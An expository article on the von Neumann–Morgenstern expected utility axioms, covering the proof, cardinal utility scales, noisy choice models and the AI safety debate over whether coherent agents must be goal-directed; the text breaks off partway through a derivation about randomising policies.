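# Approximately consistent behaviour and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms: what choices between lotteries show about an agent's utility function

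## What do the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require, and what does the theorem prove?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is the founding result of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice between options whose results depend on chance. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published their proof in 1947. The theorem is about the preferences of an agent, which may be a person, a company or a computer program. It proves that if these preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), then each possible result can be assigned a number, called its utility, so that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher probability-weighted average utility. Conversely, any preferences that can be represented this way satisfy the axioms.

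Economists rely on the theorem when they model people as maximisers of expected utility, and AI researchers rely on it when they describe a system by the goal it pursues. Both use behaviour as evidence, and behaviour fits a utility function only approximately. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not answer the question of what an imperfect fit implies about the axioms, which is easy to miss without knowing the exact terms of their result.

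### Outcomes, lotteries and policies

An outcome is a result the agent may care about, such as a sum of money or a whole course of events. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. "4,000 with probability 0.8, otherwise nothing" is a lottery, and so is 3,000 for certain, which puts probability 1 on a single outcome. Two lotteries p and r can be mixed to form another lottery, ap + (1 − a)r, which gives each outcome a times its probability in p plus 1 − a times its probability in r. One can picture a biased coin that has the agent play p with probability a and r otherwise.

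MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the theorem, *Decision Making under Risk*, state that this picture assumes an agent who cares only about final outcomes and can multiply out the probabilities. Such an agent treats two coin tosses in a row as equivalent to a single gamble with the same final odds. The notes also restrict the theory to known probabilities, which are rare outside gambling.

A preference relation compares lotteries two at a time. p ≽ q means that the agent likes p at least as well as q, p ≻ q means that it likes p strictly better, and p ~ q means that it is indifferent. A menu is the set of options from which the agent makes one choice.

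Agents that act over time do not usually pick from a printed list of lotteries. They follow a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities of acting, after every history. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short road or a long one. A fallen tree blocks the short road with probability 0.3. If the robot meets the tree, it can wait, in which case a crew clears the road in time with probability 0.5, or it can turn back. A trajectory is the complete sequence of states and actions from start to end. Here are the probabilities of each trajectory under three policies that all begin with the short road:

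| Trajectory | Always wait at the tree | Always turn back | Toss a fair coin at the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tree, delivery | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Tree, wait, road clears | 0.15 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Tree, wait, road stays shut | 0.15 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Tree, turn back | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Each column is a lottery over trajectories. The last column is the half-and-half mixture of the other two, so a policy that randomises its action at the tree produces a mixture of lotteries in the sense defined above. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the general rule. If e is the environment's probability of each observation o, and π the policy's probability of each action a, then

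Pr(o₁, a₁, …, oₙ, aₙ) = ∏ᵢ e(oᵢ | o₁, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) · π(aᵢ | o₁, a₁, …, oᵢ).

In words: multiply the chances along the path.

Bowling and colleagues take a lottery's probabilities from the environment itself. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, takes them from the agent's model of the world, so the lottery is the one the agent expects its policy to bring about. The two lotteries are the same when the model is accurate, but a robot with a wrong map chooses as if it faced a different lottery from the one it actually faces.

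The theorem does not depend on what the outcomes are. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, note that it applies to lotteries over trajectories with no additional assumptions. However, each trajectory then counts as a separate outcome, so two trajectories that differ only in their last step may have utilities that are arbitrarily far apart.

### The four axioms

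Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries p and q, the agent finds p at least as good as q (p ≽ q), q at least as good as p (q ≽ p), or both, in which case it is indifferent. A judge violates completeness if she cannot rank either a just sentence or a merciful one above the other, but would deny that they are equally good.

Transitivity requires that if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r. A diner who prefers soup to salad, salad to pasta and pasta to soup violates it.

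The usual argument for transitivity is that cyclical preferences cost an agent money. Someone who holds C, and who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, will apparently pay a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to get C back. *Why MEU?*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, points out that an agent that foresees the later offers will make the first swap and then stop. The chapter repairs the argument with a different series of offers, in which even a far-sighted agent with cyclical preferences pays a penny to end up with something it could have kept for free. Similar constructions exist for nearly all violations of the axioms. These arguments concern what an agent ought to prefer, so finding out whether a particular agent obeys the axioms still requires evidence.

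Continuity requires that, for any lotteries p ≽ q ≽ r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. Suppose someone prefers 10 pounds to 5, but would refuse any chance of death, however tiny, to get 10 instead of 5. This person violates continuity. They prefer the gamble to a sure 5 pounds if the 10 is certain, but prefer the 5 pounds if there is any risk of death, so there is no break-even probability. Textbooks state continuity in several technically different forms, but these are interchangeable in this theorem.

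Independence holds when, for any p, q and r and any a above 0 and up to 1,

p ≽ q if and only if ap + (1 − a)r ≽ aq + (1 − a)r.

If the coin lands on r, the agent gets r whatever it chose, so only the other side of the coin should affect its choice. Lecture notes from Ohio State University give an example that violates this independence condition, which they credit to the economist Mark Machina. A person prefers watching a film about Venice to staying at home. The person then chooses between two lotteries that each give a 99% chance of a trip to Venice. The remaining 1% leads to the film in one lottery and to staying at home in the other. Having just lost the trip, the person may no longer want to watch the film, and so may prefer the lottery with staying at home.

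Independence is where most of the trouble lies, and the standard way to examine it is the common ratio problem, a pair of choices between money lotteries. The first menu holds A and B, the second C and D:

- A: 4,000 with probability 0.8, otherwise nothing
- B: 3,000 for certain
- C: 4,000 with probability 0.2, otherwise nothing
- D: 3,000 with probability 0.25, otherwise nothing

The second menu is the first with every winning probability divided by four. Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, write C as 0.25A + 0.75·0 and D as 0.25B + 0.75·0, where the last term is a 75% chance of nothing. The probability of winning is therefore 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 in C and 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 in D. Independence requires an agent that prefers B to A to prefer D to C.

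Comparing expected utilities gives the same result. Suppose 4,000 has utility 1, nothing has utility 0, and 3,000 has utility x. The agent prefers B to A if x > 0.8. It prefers D to C if 0.25x > 0.2, which is again x > 0.8. No value of x makes the agent prefer both B to A and C to D, although human subjects commonly choose B and C.

Defenders of expected utility can reply that the outcomes were not described fully enough. *Why MEU?* recommends first checking that they include everything that matters to the agent, including frustration. Here, "nothing, after turning down a certain 3,000" is worse than "nothing, in a gamble that was likely to fail anyway". If these are different outcomes, C is no longer a mixture of A with the same "nothing", and the preference for B and C breaks no axiom. This reply is sometimes fair, but it also shows that the axioms constrain behaviour only relative to a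 list of outcomes, and a long enough list can make almost any choice consistent with them.

### What the theorem proves

Let u assign a number u(c) to each outcome c in a finite set, and let U(p) = Σ p(c)u(c) be the expected utility of the lottery p. The theorem has three parts.

1. If a preference relation over all lotteries satisfies the four axioms, some u exists such that p ≽ q exactly when U(p) ≥ U(q).
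2. If such a u exists, the preference relation satisfies the four axioms.
3. Two functions u and v represent the same preferences in this way exactly when v = au + b for some a > 0 and some b.

Peterson's *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem* divides the proof along the same lines. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), which uses the theorem for sequential decisions, also states it as an "if and only if". Levine gives only the famous half, from axioms to utility. The mathematics is not in dispute, and Li's *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) writes out the existence and uniqueness proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step.

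The route from utility to axioms (part 2) takes a few lines. Real numbers are always comparable and their order is transitive, so a ranking by U is complete and transitive. Expectation is linear, which means

U(ap + (1 − a)r) = aU(p) + (1 − a)U(r).

The r terms cancel in the difference U(ap + (1 − a)r) − U(aq + (1 − a)r), leaving a[U(p) − U(q)]. Since a is positive, this has the same sign as U(p) − U(q), so mixing p and q with r preserves their ranking, as independence requires. For continuity, suppose U(p) ≥ U(q) ≥ U(r). If U(p) = U(r), any mixture of p and r is as good as q. Otherwise, the mixture ap + (1 − a)r has the same expected utility as q when a = [U(q) − U(r)] / [U(p) − U(r)].

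The harder direction of the proof has to construct utilities from preferences alone. We do this, roughly following the MIT notes, by comparing each outcome with lotteries that mix the best and worst outcomes.

Completeness and transitivity guarantee a best outcome b and a worst outcome w. If the agent is indifferent between b and w, it is indifferent between all lotteries, and we can set u = 0 for every outcome. Otherwise, independence implies that among the lotteries tb + (1 − t)w, with t between 0 and 1, the agent always prefers a higher t, since raising t moves probability from w to b. By continuity, for each outcome c there is some t that makes the agent indifferent between c for certain and tb + (1 − t)w. This t is unique because the agent strictly prefers higher t, so we can define u(c) to be this t.

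By independence, we can replace each outcome c of any lottery p with an equally good mixture of b and w without changing the lottery's value. The resulting lottery gives the best outcome, b, with probability U(p) = Σ p(c)u(c) and the worst, w, otherwise. Since the agent always prefers a higher chance of b, it ranks lotteries by U.

The common ratio problem illustrates the construction. The best prize, 4,000, has utility 1, and the worst, nothing, has utility 0. Suppose the agent is indifferent between 3,000 for certain and an 85% chance of 4,000. Then u(3,000) = 0.85. The agent prefers B, the certain 3,000, to A, an 80% chance of 4,000, because B's expected utility is 0.85 and A's is 0.8. It also prefers D, a 25% chance of 3,000, to C, a 20% chance of 4,000, because D's expected utility is 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 and C's is 0.2. The one indifference determines the agent's preferences in both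 menus and among all other lotteries over these three prizes.

The MIT notes also illustrate independence geometrically. Each lottery is a point, with its probability of 3,000 on the horizontal axis and its probability of 4,000 on the vertical axis. Under the axioms, the agent's indifference curves are parallel straight lines. A is at (0, 0.8), B at (1, 0), C at (0, 0.2) and D at (0.25, 0), so the segments from A to B and from C to D both have slope −0.8. If the agent's indifference lines are steeper than that, it prefers B and D. If they are flatter, it prefers A and C. An agent that chooses B and C must have indifference curves that bend or fan out.

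Part 3 fixes how much the numbers mean. The zero and the unit are free, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and everything else is determined. Squaring the utilities in the example keeps 4,000 above 3,000 above nothing, but it lowers u(3,000) from 0.85 to 0.7225, and the agent would now prefer A to B. The order of the sure outcomes survives and the preferences over lotteries do not. This is why the scale is cardinal: ratios of utility differences have meaning. Bowling and colleagues show how to state a comparison of differences with no numbers in sight. The step from y up to x equals the step from z up to v exactly when the agent is indifferent between a fair coin toss over x and z and a fair coin toss over y and v. (There are other ways to arrive at a cardinal scale, some of which have nothing to do with lotteries.)

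The theorem does not imply that the agent computes u or knows about it. It is compatible with treating utility as basic and deriving from it what the agent should prefer, and also with treating preference as basic and u as a summary of it.

### From a record of choices back to the axioms

Part 2 assumes that the agent ranks every pair of lotteries by exact expected utility, and an observer never knows this. An observer has only some choices, from some menus, and a utility function that fits them imperfectly. Seeing an agent behave much like an expected utility maximiser therefore does not establish, through part 2, that it satisfies the axioms, even approximately. The inference has four separate gaps, and closing one does not close the rest.

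The axioms are about preferences, but we observe choices. To infer preferences from choices, *Why MEU?* explicitly assumes that the agent always chooses a most preferred option. Even with that assumption, a single choice of B over A could reflect either a strict preference or indifference. Completeness is even harder to infer, because a judge who cannot rank justice against mercy still has to pass a sentence, and it may be the same sentence that a judge who can rank them would pass.

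The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines a utility function as representing a preference only if it ranks all lotteries correctly. A record of only the choice between A and B fits some utility function whichever was chosen, because u(3,000) can lie on either side of 0.8. The second menu is needed to test independence. If an agent acts through a policy, an observer's evidence is limited further, because the environment restricts which lotteries the agent can bring about. No policy guarantees the delivery robot "short road, no tree", so the observer will never see the robot choose or reject that lottery, even though the axioms apply to that lottery too.

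A utility function can also fit an agent's choices closely but not exactly. Suppose 4,000 has a utility of 1, nothing has 0, and 3,000 has 0.79. An agent that chooses B over A loses 0.01 in expected utility, a hundredth of the difference between the worst outcome and the best. If it then chooses C over D, it loses nothing, since C has an expected utility of 0.2 and D has 0.1975. This agent almost maximises expected utility, but its two choices, read as strict preferences, contradict independence. Chambers and Echenique replace the exact axiom with one that may fail by up to a measured amount.

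Finally, real agents don't always make the same choice from the same menu. A person who faces the menu of A and B on ten different days may take B on nine of them and A on the other. A preference relation doesn't allow this unless the person is indifferent or made a mistake, so independence has to be restated in terms of choice probabilities before anyone can test it. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) describes a strict version, due to the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, under which the agent must choose B over A exactly as often as it chooses D over C. A looser version counts a violation only when the agent chooses the safer lottery more often in one menu and the riskier lottery more often in the other. An agent that takes B nine times in ten and D six times in ten fails the strict version and passes the looser one.

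## Does having a cardinal utility function mean obeying the axioms?

An agent can have a cardinal utility scale without obeying the axioms, since its choices between lotteries can break independence. Conversely, even if an agent satisfies all four axioms and an observer can fit a cardinal scale to its choices without error, a lottery's utility on that scale may differ from the average utility of its outcomes.

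Economists have mixed up the two properties since the theorem appeared. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and his followers found that they could explain what consumers buy from the order of their preferences alone, so any increasing transformation of a utility function would work equally well. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allowed far fewer transformations. Some economists took this as the return of the older measurable utility, a quantity of satisfaction, while others insisted that the new function was ordinal. Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, credit Daniel Ellsberg with being the first to clarify the peculiar sense in which von Neumann and Morgenstern had used the concept of measurable utility, in a 1954 paper on its classic and current notions. In the same year, the statistician Leonard Savage warned against confusing their function with "the now almost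 obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations". Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, quotes this warning alongside Kenneth Arrow's verdict that cardinal utility under certainty is "a meaningless concept".

Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, call a utility function relatively cardinal if it is unique up to the choice of zero and unit *within a given format of representation*. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the format is to rank lotteries by the probability-weighted average of u. Without that restriction, other functions can represent the same ranking. If U(p) is the expected utility of lottery p, then exp(U(p)) ranks all lotteries in the same order, and so does U(p)² if no utility is negative. A claim that an agent has a cardinal utility function is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the formula in which the utilities appear, and most such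 formulas contain no probabilities.

### Four routes to a cardinal scale

The theorem derives a cardinal utility function from choices between lotteries. It guarantees that the agent ranks every lottery by expected utility only if the axioms hold at all probabilities. Under suitable conditions, preferences among even-chance lotteries are enough to fix a cardinal scale, but an agent that ranks those lotteries by expected utility might follow a quite different rule when the probabilities are 0.2 or 0.8.

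Even odds can also be hard to arrange. Baccelli and Mongin describe a 1957 experiment in which Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel needed an event that their subjects would treat as exactly as likely as its opposite. The subjects cared whether a coin landed heads or tails, and whether a die showed an odd or even number, so the experimenters used a die with one of two nonsense syllables, ZEJ or ZOJ, on each face. They then used bets of a few cents to measure utility differences, though the data did not show whether the subjects maximised expected utility.

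Judgements of preference differences need no chance event. Suppes and Muriel Winet imagined a housewife who owns a toaster and a waxer, and who may trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice shows which improvement she values more. Write wx ≽ yz if she values the step from x up to w at least as much as the step from z up to y. Given suitable axioms, there is a function u such that

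wx ≽ yz if and only if u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z).

One of these axioms is that if the step from x to w is at least as good as the step from z to y, then the step back from y to z is at least as good as the step back from w to x. There must also be enough options to leave no gaps in the scale. *On the notion of measurable utility* (Caldini, 2022) meets this requirement by assuming that the set of alternatives is connected and separable. The resulting notion of utility is equivalent to one that Ragnar Frisch proposed in 1926, two decades before the theorem.

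The housewife's trades do not restrict how she gambles. Suppose she ranks lotteries by their worst possible result. In the common ratio problem she prefers B, the certain 3,000, to A, an 80% chance of 4,000. She is indifferent between C and D, because both may leave her with nothing. Independence requires her to prefer D to C, so she breaks an axiom even though she has a cardinal utility function.

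Additive separability gives a scale when the options have several parts, such as quantities of different goods or incomes on different days. The format is

U(x₁, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

With three or more parts that matter, the main condition is that the agent's preferences over any group of parts do not depend on the levels of the others. For instance, how it would trade Monday's income against Tuesday's must not depend on Wednesday's. The scale is cardinal because changes in one part can be used to measure changes in another. Suppose a rise in Monday's income from 100 to 150 exactly makes up for a cut in Tuesday's from 80 to 60, and so does a rise in Monday's from 150 to 220. Then the two rises add equal amounts of utility. Again, the agent has revealed nothing about its attitude to risk.

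Several of these constructions share a mathematical core. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu 1983, first published in 1960) treats random options, random choice and separable goods with a single theorem about three families of curves in a plane. For two goods, these are the curves along which the first good is constant, those along which the second is constant, and the indifference curves. The theorem gives the conditions under which a continuous stretching of the plane can turn each family into a set of parallel straight lines. When this is possible, the two goods have utility scales that add up to the utility of the combination.

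Choice frequencies are the last route, and the one that matters most for noisy data. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each option x has an average value μₓ, and that the value a person perceives at any moment varies around it with a normal distribution. The person chooses whichever option seems better at the time, so

Pr(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two perceived values. AI researchers have fitted this model to the choices of language models. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a close relative in 1952, in which each option has a positive strength v:

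Pr(x over y) = vₓ/(vₓ + vᵧ) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sₓ − sᵧ))), with s = ln v.

R. Duncan Luce extended this in 1959 to menus of any size. The probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options on the menu. He derived the rule by assuming that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available.

In all of these models, the difference between two options on the scale determines how often the agent picks one over the other. The models are testable because the difference between x and z must equal the difference between x and y plus the difference between y and z. If an agent takes x over y nine times in ten, and y over z nine times in ten, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that it takes x over z 98.8% of the time. Thurstone's model predicts 99.5% if σ is the same for every pair.

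Savage raised an objection in a letter to Luce. A boy slightly prefers a pony to an ordinary bicycle, and a better bicycle to the pony, but finds both choices hard. He always picks the better bicycle over the ordinary one. If he follows each slight preference 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that he picks the better bicycle over the ordinary one only 60% of the time. No scale of this kind fits his frequencies, even though his preferences are transitive and sensible, and may well extend to lotteries in a way that satisfies every axiom.

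### A cardinal scale with a broken axiom

The housewife who looks only at the worst result is an extreme case, and her scale comes from trades that involve no risk. A more realistic agent has a cardinal scale that we can measure from its choices between lotteries, but it still breaks the independence axiom.

Rank-dependent utility is a family of models in which the agent distorts probabilities before it averages, and the weight on each prize depends on how the prize ranks among the others in the lottery. For a lottery that gives a better prize x with probability p and a worse prize z otherwise, the value is

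g(p)w(x) + (1 − g(p))w(z).

Chambers and Echenique use a version with functional forms from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky and parameters that George Wu and Richard Gonzalez estimated. The utility of money is w(x) = x^0.54, and the weight is

g(p) = p^0.74 / (p^0.74 + (1 − p)^0.74)^(1/0.74).

If we rescale utility so that 3,000 scores 1 and nothing scores 0, then 4,000 scores (4/3)^0.54, or about 1.168. The four lotteries of the common ratio problem come out as follows:

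| Lottery | Chance of winning | Weight g(p) | Utility of the prize | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.700 | 1.168 | 0.818 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.251 | 1.168 | 0.293 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.291 | 1.000 | 0.291 |

The agent picks B from the first menu and C from the second, which violates independence. In both menus, the riskier lottery offers a prize worth 17% more, but the chance of winning is one fifth lower. Going from certainty to 0.8 lowers the weight by 30%, which the larger prize doesn't make up for, but going from 0.25 to 0.2 lowers it by only 14%, so the agent takes the riskier lottery.

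The utility function w is nevertheless unique up to its zero and unit. Replacing w by aw + b, with a positive, turns every value V into aV + b and leaves the ranking alone. To see that there is no further freedom, consider lotteries in which a fair coin decides between two prizes. Find the amount x₁ for which the agent is indifferent between these two:

- x₁ on heads, nothing on tails
- 1,000 on heads, 500 on tails

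Equating their values gives

w(x₁) − w(1,000) = [(1 − g(½))/g(½)] · [w(500) − w(0)].

The observer then replaces 1,000 by x₁ in the second lottery and finds the amount x₂ in the first that restores indifference. The right-hand side of the equation stays the same, so the step from x₁ to x₂ has the same utility as the step from 1,000 to x₁. For this agent, x₁ is about 2,900 and x₂ about 5,680. The observer can conclude that the two steps are equal in utility without knowing g, since the same unknown factor multiplies both. Smaller amounts on tails give smaller steps, and with small enough steps the observer can determine w to any precision.

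This is the same method as for Monday's and Tuesday's pay, with the better and worse prizes replacing the two days. For fixed probabilities, rank-dependent utility is additively separable across ranks, as long as the prizes keep their order. That restriction makes the mathematics more delicate than in the ordinary separable case. Wakker (1993), in *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets*, characterises additive scales under this restriction and remarks that earlier work had underestimated the difficulties.

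Which lotteries the observer offers also matters. Each of the four lotteries in the common ratio problem pays a single prize or nothing, so its value is a product, g(p)w(x). Squaring both factors leaves the order of these products unchanged, so an observer who offered only lotteries of this type could not tell w from w². To distinguish them, the observer would also need lotteries with two winning prizes, like those decided by the coin.

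The usual method gives the wrong scale if the observer wrongly assumes expected utility. The rank-dependent agent is indifferent between 3,000 for certain and a 93.7% chance of 4,000. Suppose 4,000 has utility 1 and winning nothing has utility 0. An experimenter who treats the break-even probability as the utility of 3,000 gets 0.94, but under the agent's own w it is 0.86. The experimenter would then wrongly predict that the agent chooses D over C. Experimenters spent decades measuring the utility of money by assuming expected utility. *Expected utility theory and experimental utility measurement, 1950–1985* (Moscati, 2017) traces how the confidence of the 1950s gave way, from the mid-1970s, to scepticism about both the theory and the measurements based on it.

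### An agent that obeys the axioms and fails the averaging check

An agent can satisfy every axiom and still fail a natural test for expected utility. The test is to fit a utility scale to the agent's choice frequencies, with lotteries among the options, and then check whether each lottery's fitted utility equals the average of its outcomes' utilities.

Suppose an agent has an expected utility U(p) for every lottery, with the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0, but its choices are noisy in the following way:

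Pr(p over q) = 1/(1 + exp(−4[√U(p) − √U(q)])).

The observer does not know about the square root and fits the Bradley–Terry formula. The comparison below shows how often the agent makes three of its choices, and how often a second agent makes them if its frequencies depend in the same way on U itself. The numbers in brackets are log-odds, which the formula equates with differences on the fitted scale.

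| Choice | Frequencies depend on √U | Frequencies depend on U |
|---|---|---|
| Best outcome over an even chance of best and worst | 76% (1.17) | 88% (2.00) |
| Even chance of best and worst over worst outcome | 94% (2.83) | 88% (2.00) |
| Best outcome over worst outcome | 98% (4.00) | 98% (4.00) |

The formula fits the square-root agent exactly, since 1.17 and 2.83 add up to 4.00, so the observer can't detect the problem from a poor fit. On a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, the even chance has a value of 2.83/4, or 0.71. The average value of its outcomes is 0.5, so the agent fails the check by a wide margin.

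Yet its preferences are those of an expected utility maximiser. Say that the agent prefers p to q if it chooses p more than half the time. The square root is an increasing function, so this happens exactly when U(p) > U(q), and all four axioms follow. If 3,000 has a utility of 0.85 and 4,000 a utility of 1, the agent chooses B over A 52.8% of the time and D over C 51.4% of the time, both in the direction that independence requires. (It fails Gul and Pesendorfer's strict version of independence, but so does the agent in the right-hand column.)

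The square root may look contrived. It has a simple interpretation, though, because

√U(p) − √U(q) = [U(p) − U(q)] / [√U(p) + √U(q)].

The agent responds to differences in expected utility, but less strongly when the options are better. People judge weights similarly, noticing an extra 100 grams in a light parcel but not in a heavy one. We have no general reason to expect an agent's mistakes to be equally frequent at the top and bottom of its utility scale.

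The same kind of failure can occur when the scale comes from judgements of preference differences. Baccelli and Mongin endorse Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 argument that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms contain nothing about strength of preference, so the utility differences they yield describe attitudes to risk. Someone might regard the step from nothing to 3,000 as being as big an improvement as the step from 3,000 to 4,000, and still be indifferent between a certain 3,000 and an 85% chance of 4,000 with nothing otherwise. If nothing has utility 0 and 4,000 has utility 1, then 3,000 has utility 0.5 on the scale of preference differences and 0.85 on the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale. Averaging utilities on the first scale will mispredict this person's choices between gambles, even if the person obeys every axiom.

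The averaging check therefore tests the axioms together with an assumption about what the fitted scale measures, which for choice frequencies is an assumption about noise. If the check fails, the agent may violate the axioms or the assumption may be wrong. Success is more informative, because if the fitted scale correctly identifies which of any two lotteries the agent chooses more often, and is also linear in probability, then the agent's majority choices maximise expected utility. The lotteries must include intermediate prizes, because any agent that always prefers better odds, including the rank-dependent agent, satisfies independence among lotteries over only the best and worst outcomes.

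An observer can also avoid the noise assumption by looking only at which option the agent chooses more often, not how much more often. Suppose the square-root agent chooses between a guaranteed outcome c and an even chance of the best and worst outcomes, and picks each half the time. Both options then have an expected utility of 0.5. If the observer mixes each with the same third lottery in the same proportion, the agent will again split its choices evenly, as independence requires, whatever function of U governs its mistakes.

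## Can any policy be described as maximising expected utility over trajectories?

Yes, if the policy is deterministic, and the utility function takes one line to write down. Let π be a policy that picks a single action after every history. For each trajectory τ, define

u(τ) = 1 if every action in τ is the one π picks at that point, and u(τ) = 0 otherwise.

π produces only trajectories with utility 1, whatever the environment does, so its expected utility is 1 in every environment, the highest any lottery can have. Ranking lotteries over trajectories by the expected value of u also satisfies all four axioms, by the easy half of the theorem. So even knowing what one deterministic policy does after every possible history is never enough to refute the claim that the agent maximises expected utility.

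For the delivery robot that always waits at the fallen tree, u is 0 for the trajectory in which the robot turns back and 1 for the other three. Waiting then has an expected utility of 1, turning back has 0.70, and choosing between them by coin toss has 0.85. For the robot that always turns back, the same construction gives a different u, under which turning back has an expected utility of 1 and waiting has 0.70. In both cases u only restates the policy, so it adds no predictions.

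Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give a step-by-step version for deterministic policies that look only at the current state. The agent earns +1 for each action that matches the policy and −1 for each that doesn't. This works if all trajectories are equally long. If they aren't, the agent may earn more by deviating. For example, when the policy's next action would end the trajectory, taking it earns 1, while one wrong action followed by ten right ones earns 9. Using 0 for a match and −1 for a deviation fixes this, because following the policy then earns a total of 0, which is the maximum possible.

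### The dispute over coherent agents

The construction became central to a dispute among AI safety researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that strong optimisation removes any behaviour that predictably wastes what an agent wants, so highly optimised agents appear coherent, meaning that they look like expected utility maximisers. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out Rohin Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The usual example, which also appears in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, is a creature that just twitches.

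Shah's first premise is correct for deterministic policies and utilities over trajectories. The replies are attempts to make it false by restricting what the utility function may depend on.

Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) compares assigning utilities to snapshots of the world at one moment with assigning them to complete trajectories. Suppose an agent pays 50 dollars to go from San Francisco to San Jose, 50 more to go on to Berkeley, and another 50 to return to San Francisco. If utilities belong to snapshots, the agent's preferences look cyclical, provided it could have stayed where it was. But an agent with utilities over trajectories may like round trips, and no set of observed choices can be incoherent under that definition.

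Ngo did not think that snapshots were the answer. An author may want to write a book that at least one person reads in every one of the next thousand years, and no snapshot of the world need contain enough information to tell whether this happened. No theorem forbids such a goal. Ngo also noted that nobody ever returns to exactly the same snapshot, since the traveller comes home older, with new memories and perhaps sunburnt. He concluded that formal coherence is no use for predicting real behaviour. (He later added that he was no longer confident in his two definitions, though he stood by the broad thrust.)

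The point about sunburn proves less than the point about the book. It rules out every contradiction only if the observer counts every difference between snapshots as a difference in outcome. Ngo grants that if someone refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later, we would take this as evidence of incoherent preferences, even though the person now remembers refusing. His argument does show that an observer must decide which differences matter, and that the axioms do not specify which ones do.

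*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, restricts the utility function to depend only on the state at the final time. It also assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the agent sees the full state. Suppose a building has a front door and a side door, and both lead to prize rooms A and B. A policy goes to A from the front door and to B from the side door. If the policy is optimal, A must be at least as good as B, because the agent could have reached B from the front door. By the same reasoning, B must be at least as good as A, so the two rooms have equal value. If such equalities link all the final states, the policy is optimal only for a utility function that gives them all the same value. This happens, for example, when an agent stays put in every room although it could walk to any other.

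The proof also works for approximately optimal policies. If the policy is within ε of the best achievable value from every starting point, the two final states in each conflict of this kind differ in utility by at most ε, and two final states linked by a chain of k conflicts differ by at most kε. So if the best final state has utility 1, the worst has utility 0, and a chain of k conflicts links them, the policy must fall at least 1/k short of the best achievable value from some starting point.

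So if utility depends only on final states, Shah's first premise fails unless we count total indifference as a utility function. But applying the theorem requires knowing what the agent would do from states it may never visit. The theorem also contains no lotteries, so it tests whether the agent ranks final states consistently and has no bearing on independence. Readers pointed out in the comments on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* that it rules out no behaviour when no two paths lead to the same state. If the state records which door the agent used, "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are different final states, and the conflict disappears.

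Wentworth and Lorell accept that the theorem depends on the restriction. They compare it to electric fields. For any field, some arrangement of charges would produce it, but far fewer fields are possible in a region that contains no charges. In their view, coherence constrains how an agent acts at times and places that it does not value for their own sake, when it is working towards something distant. This describes the theorem well, but an agent's fit to some utility function doesn't show whether it has distant goals.

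Another proposal keeps utilities on trajectories but groups the trajectories into coarser outcomes. Two trajectories count as the same outcome if no process that shapes agents, such as training or natural selection, would treat them differently. No such process would distinguish trajectories that differ only in the exact order of a creature's twitches, so no utility function over these outcomes can depend on that order.

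Grouping trajectories gives the theory content, sometimes even when we observe only a single policy. Suppose the delivery robot's trajectories fall into two classes, those that deliver in time and those that don't. The robot can stay in the depot, where the chance of delivering in time is 0. It can take the short road and turn back at the tree, with a chance of 0.70, or take the short road and wait, with a chance of 0.85. A robot that prefers to deliver in time will wait, and one that prefers not to will stay in the depot. Turning back is optimal only if the robot is indifferent between the two classes. However, the classes now depend on an empirical claim about what trainers can detect, and an agent may care about differences that its trainers cannot see.

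### Policies that randomise

The indicator construction fails when the policy is random. If we set u = 1 whenever every action is one that the policy *might* take, then any other policy that takes only those actions is equally good, whatever their probabilities. A short proof shows that this is unavoidable.

Let the number of steps, actions and observations be finite, and let π give every action a positive probability after every history. Now have the agent make its random draws in advance. For each history h it draws an action from π's probabilities at h, writes the result in a table, and then follows the table. No history comes up twice in one run, so each trajectory is exactly as likely as before. A filled-in table is a deterministic policy d, and the chance of drawing it is

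w(d) = ∏ₕ π(d(h) | h).

All these factors are positive, so w(d) > 0 for every deterministic policy. The expected utility of π is the average

U(π) = Σ w(d)U(d).

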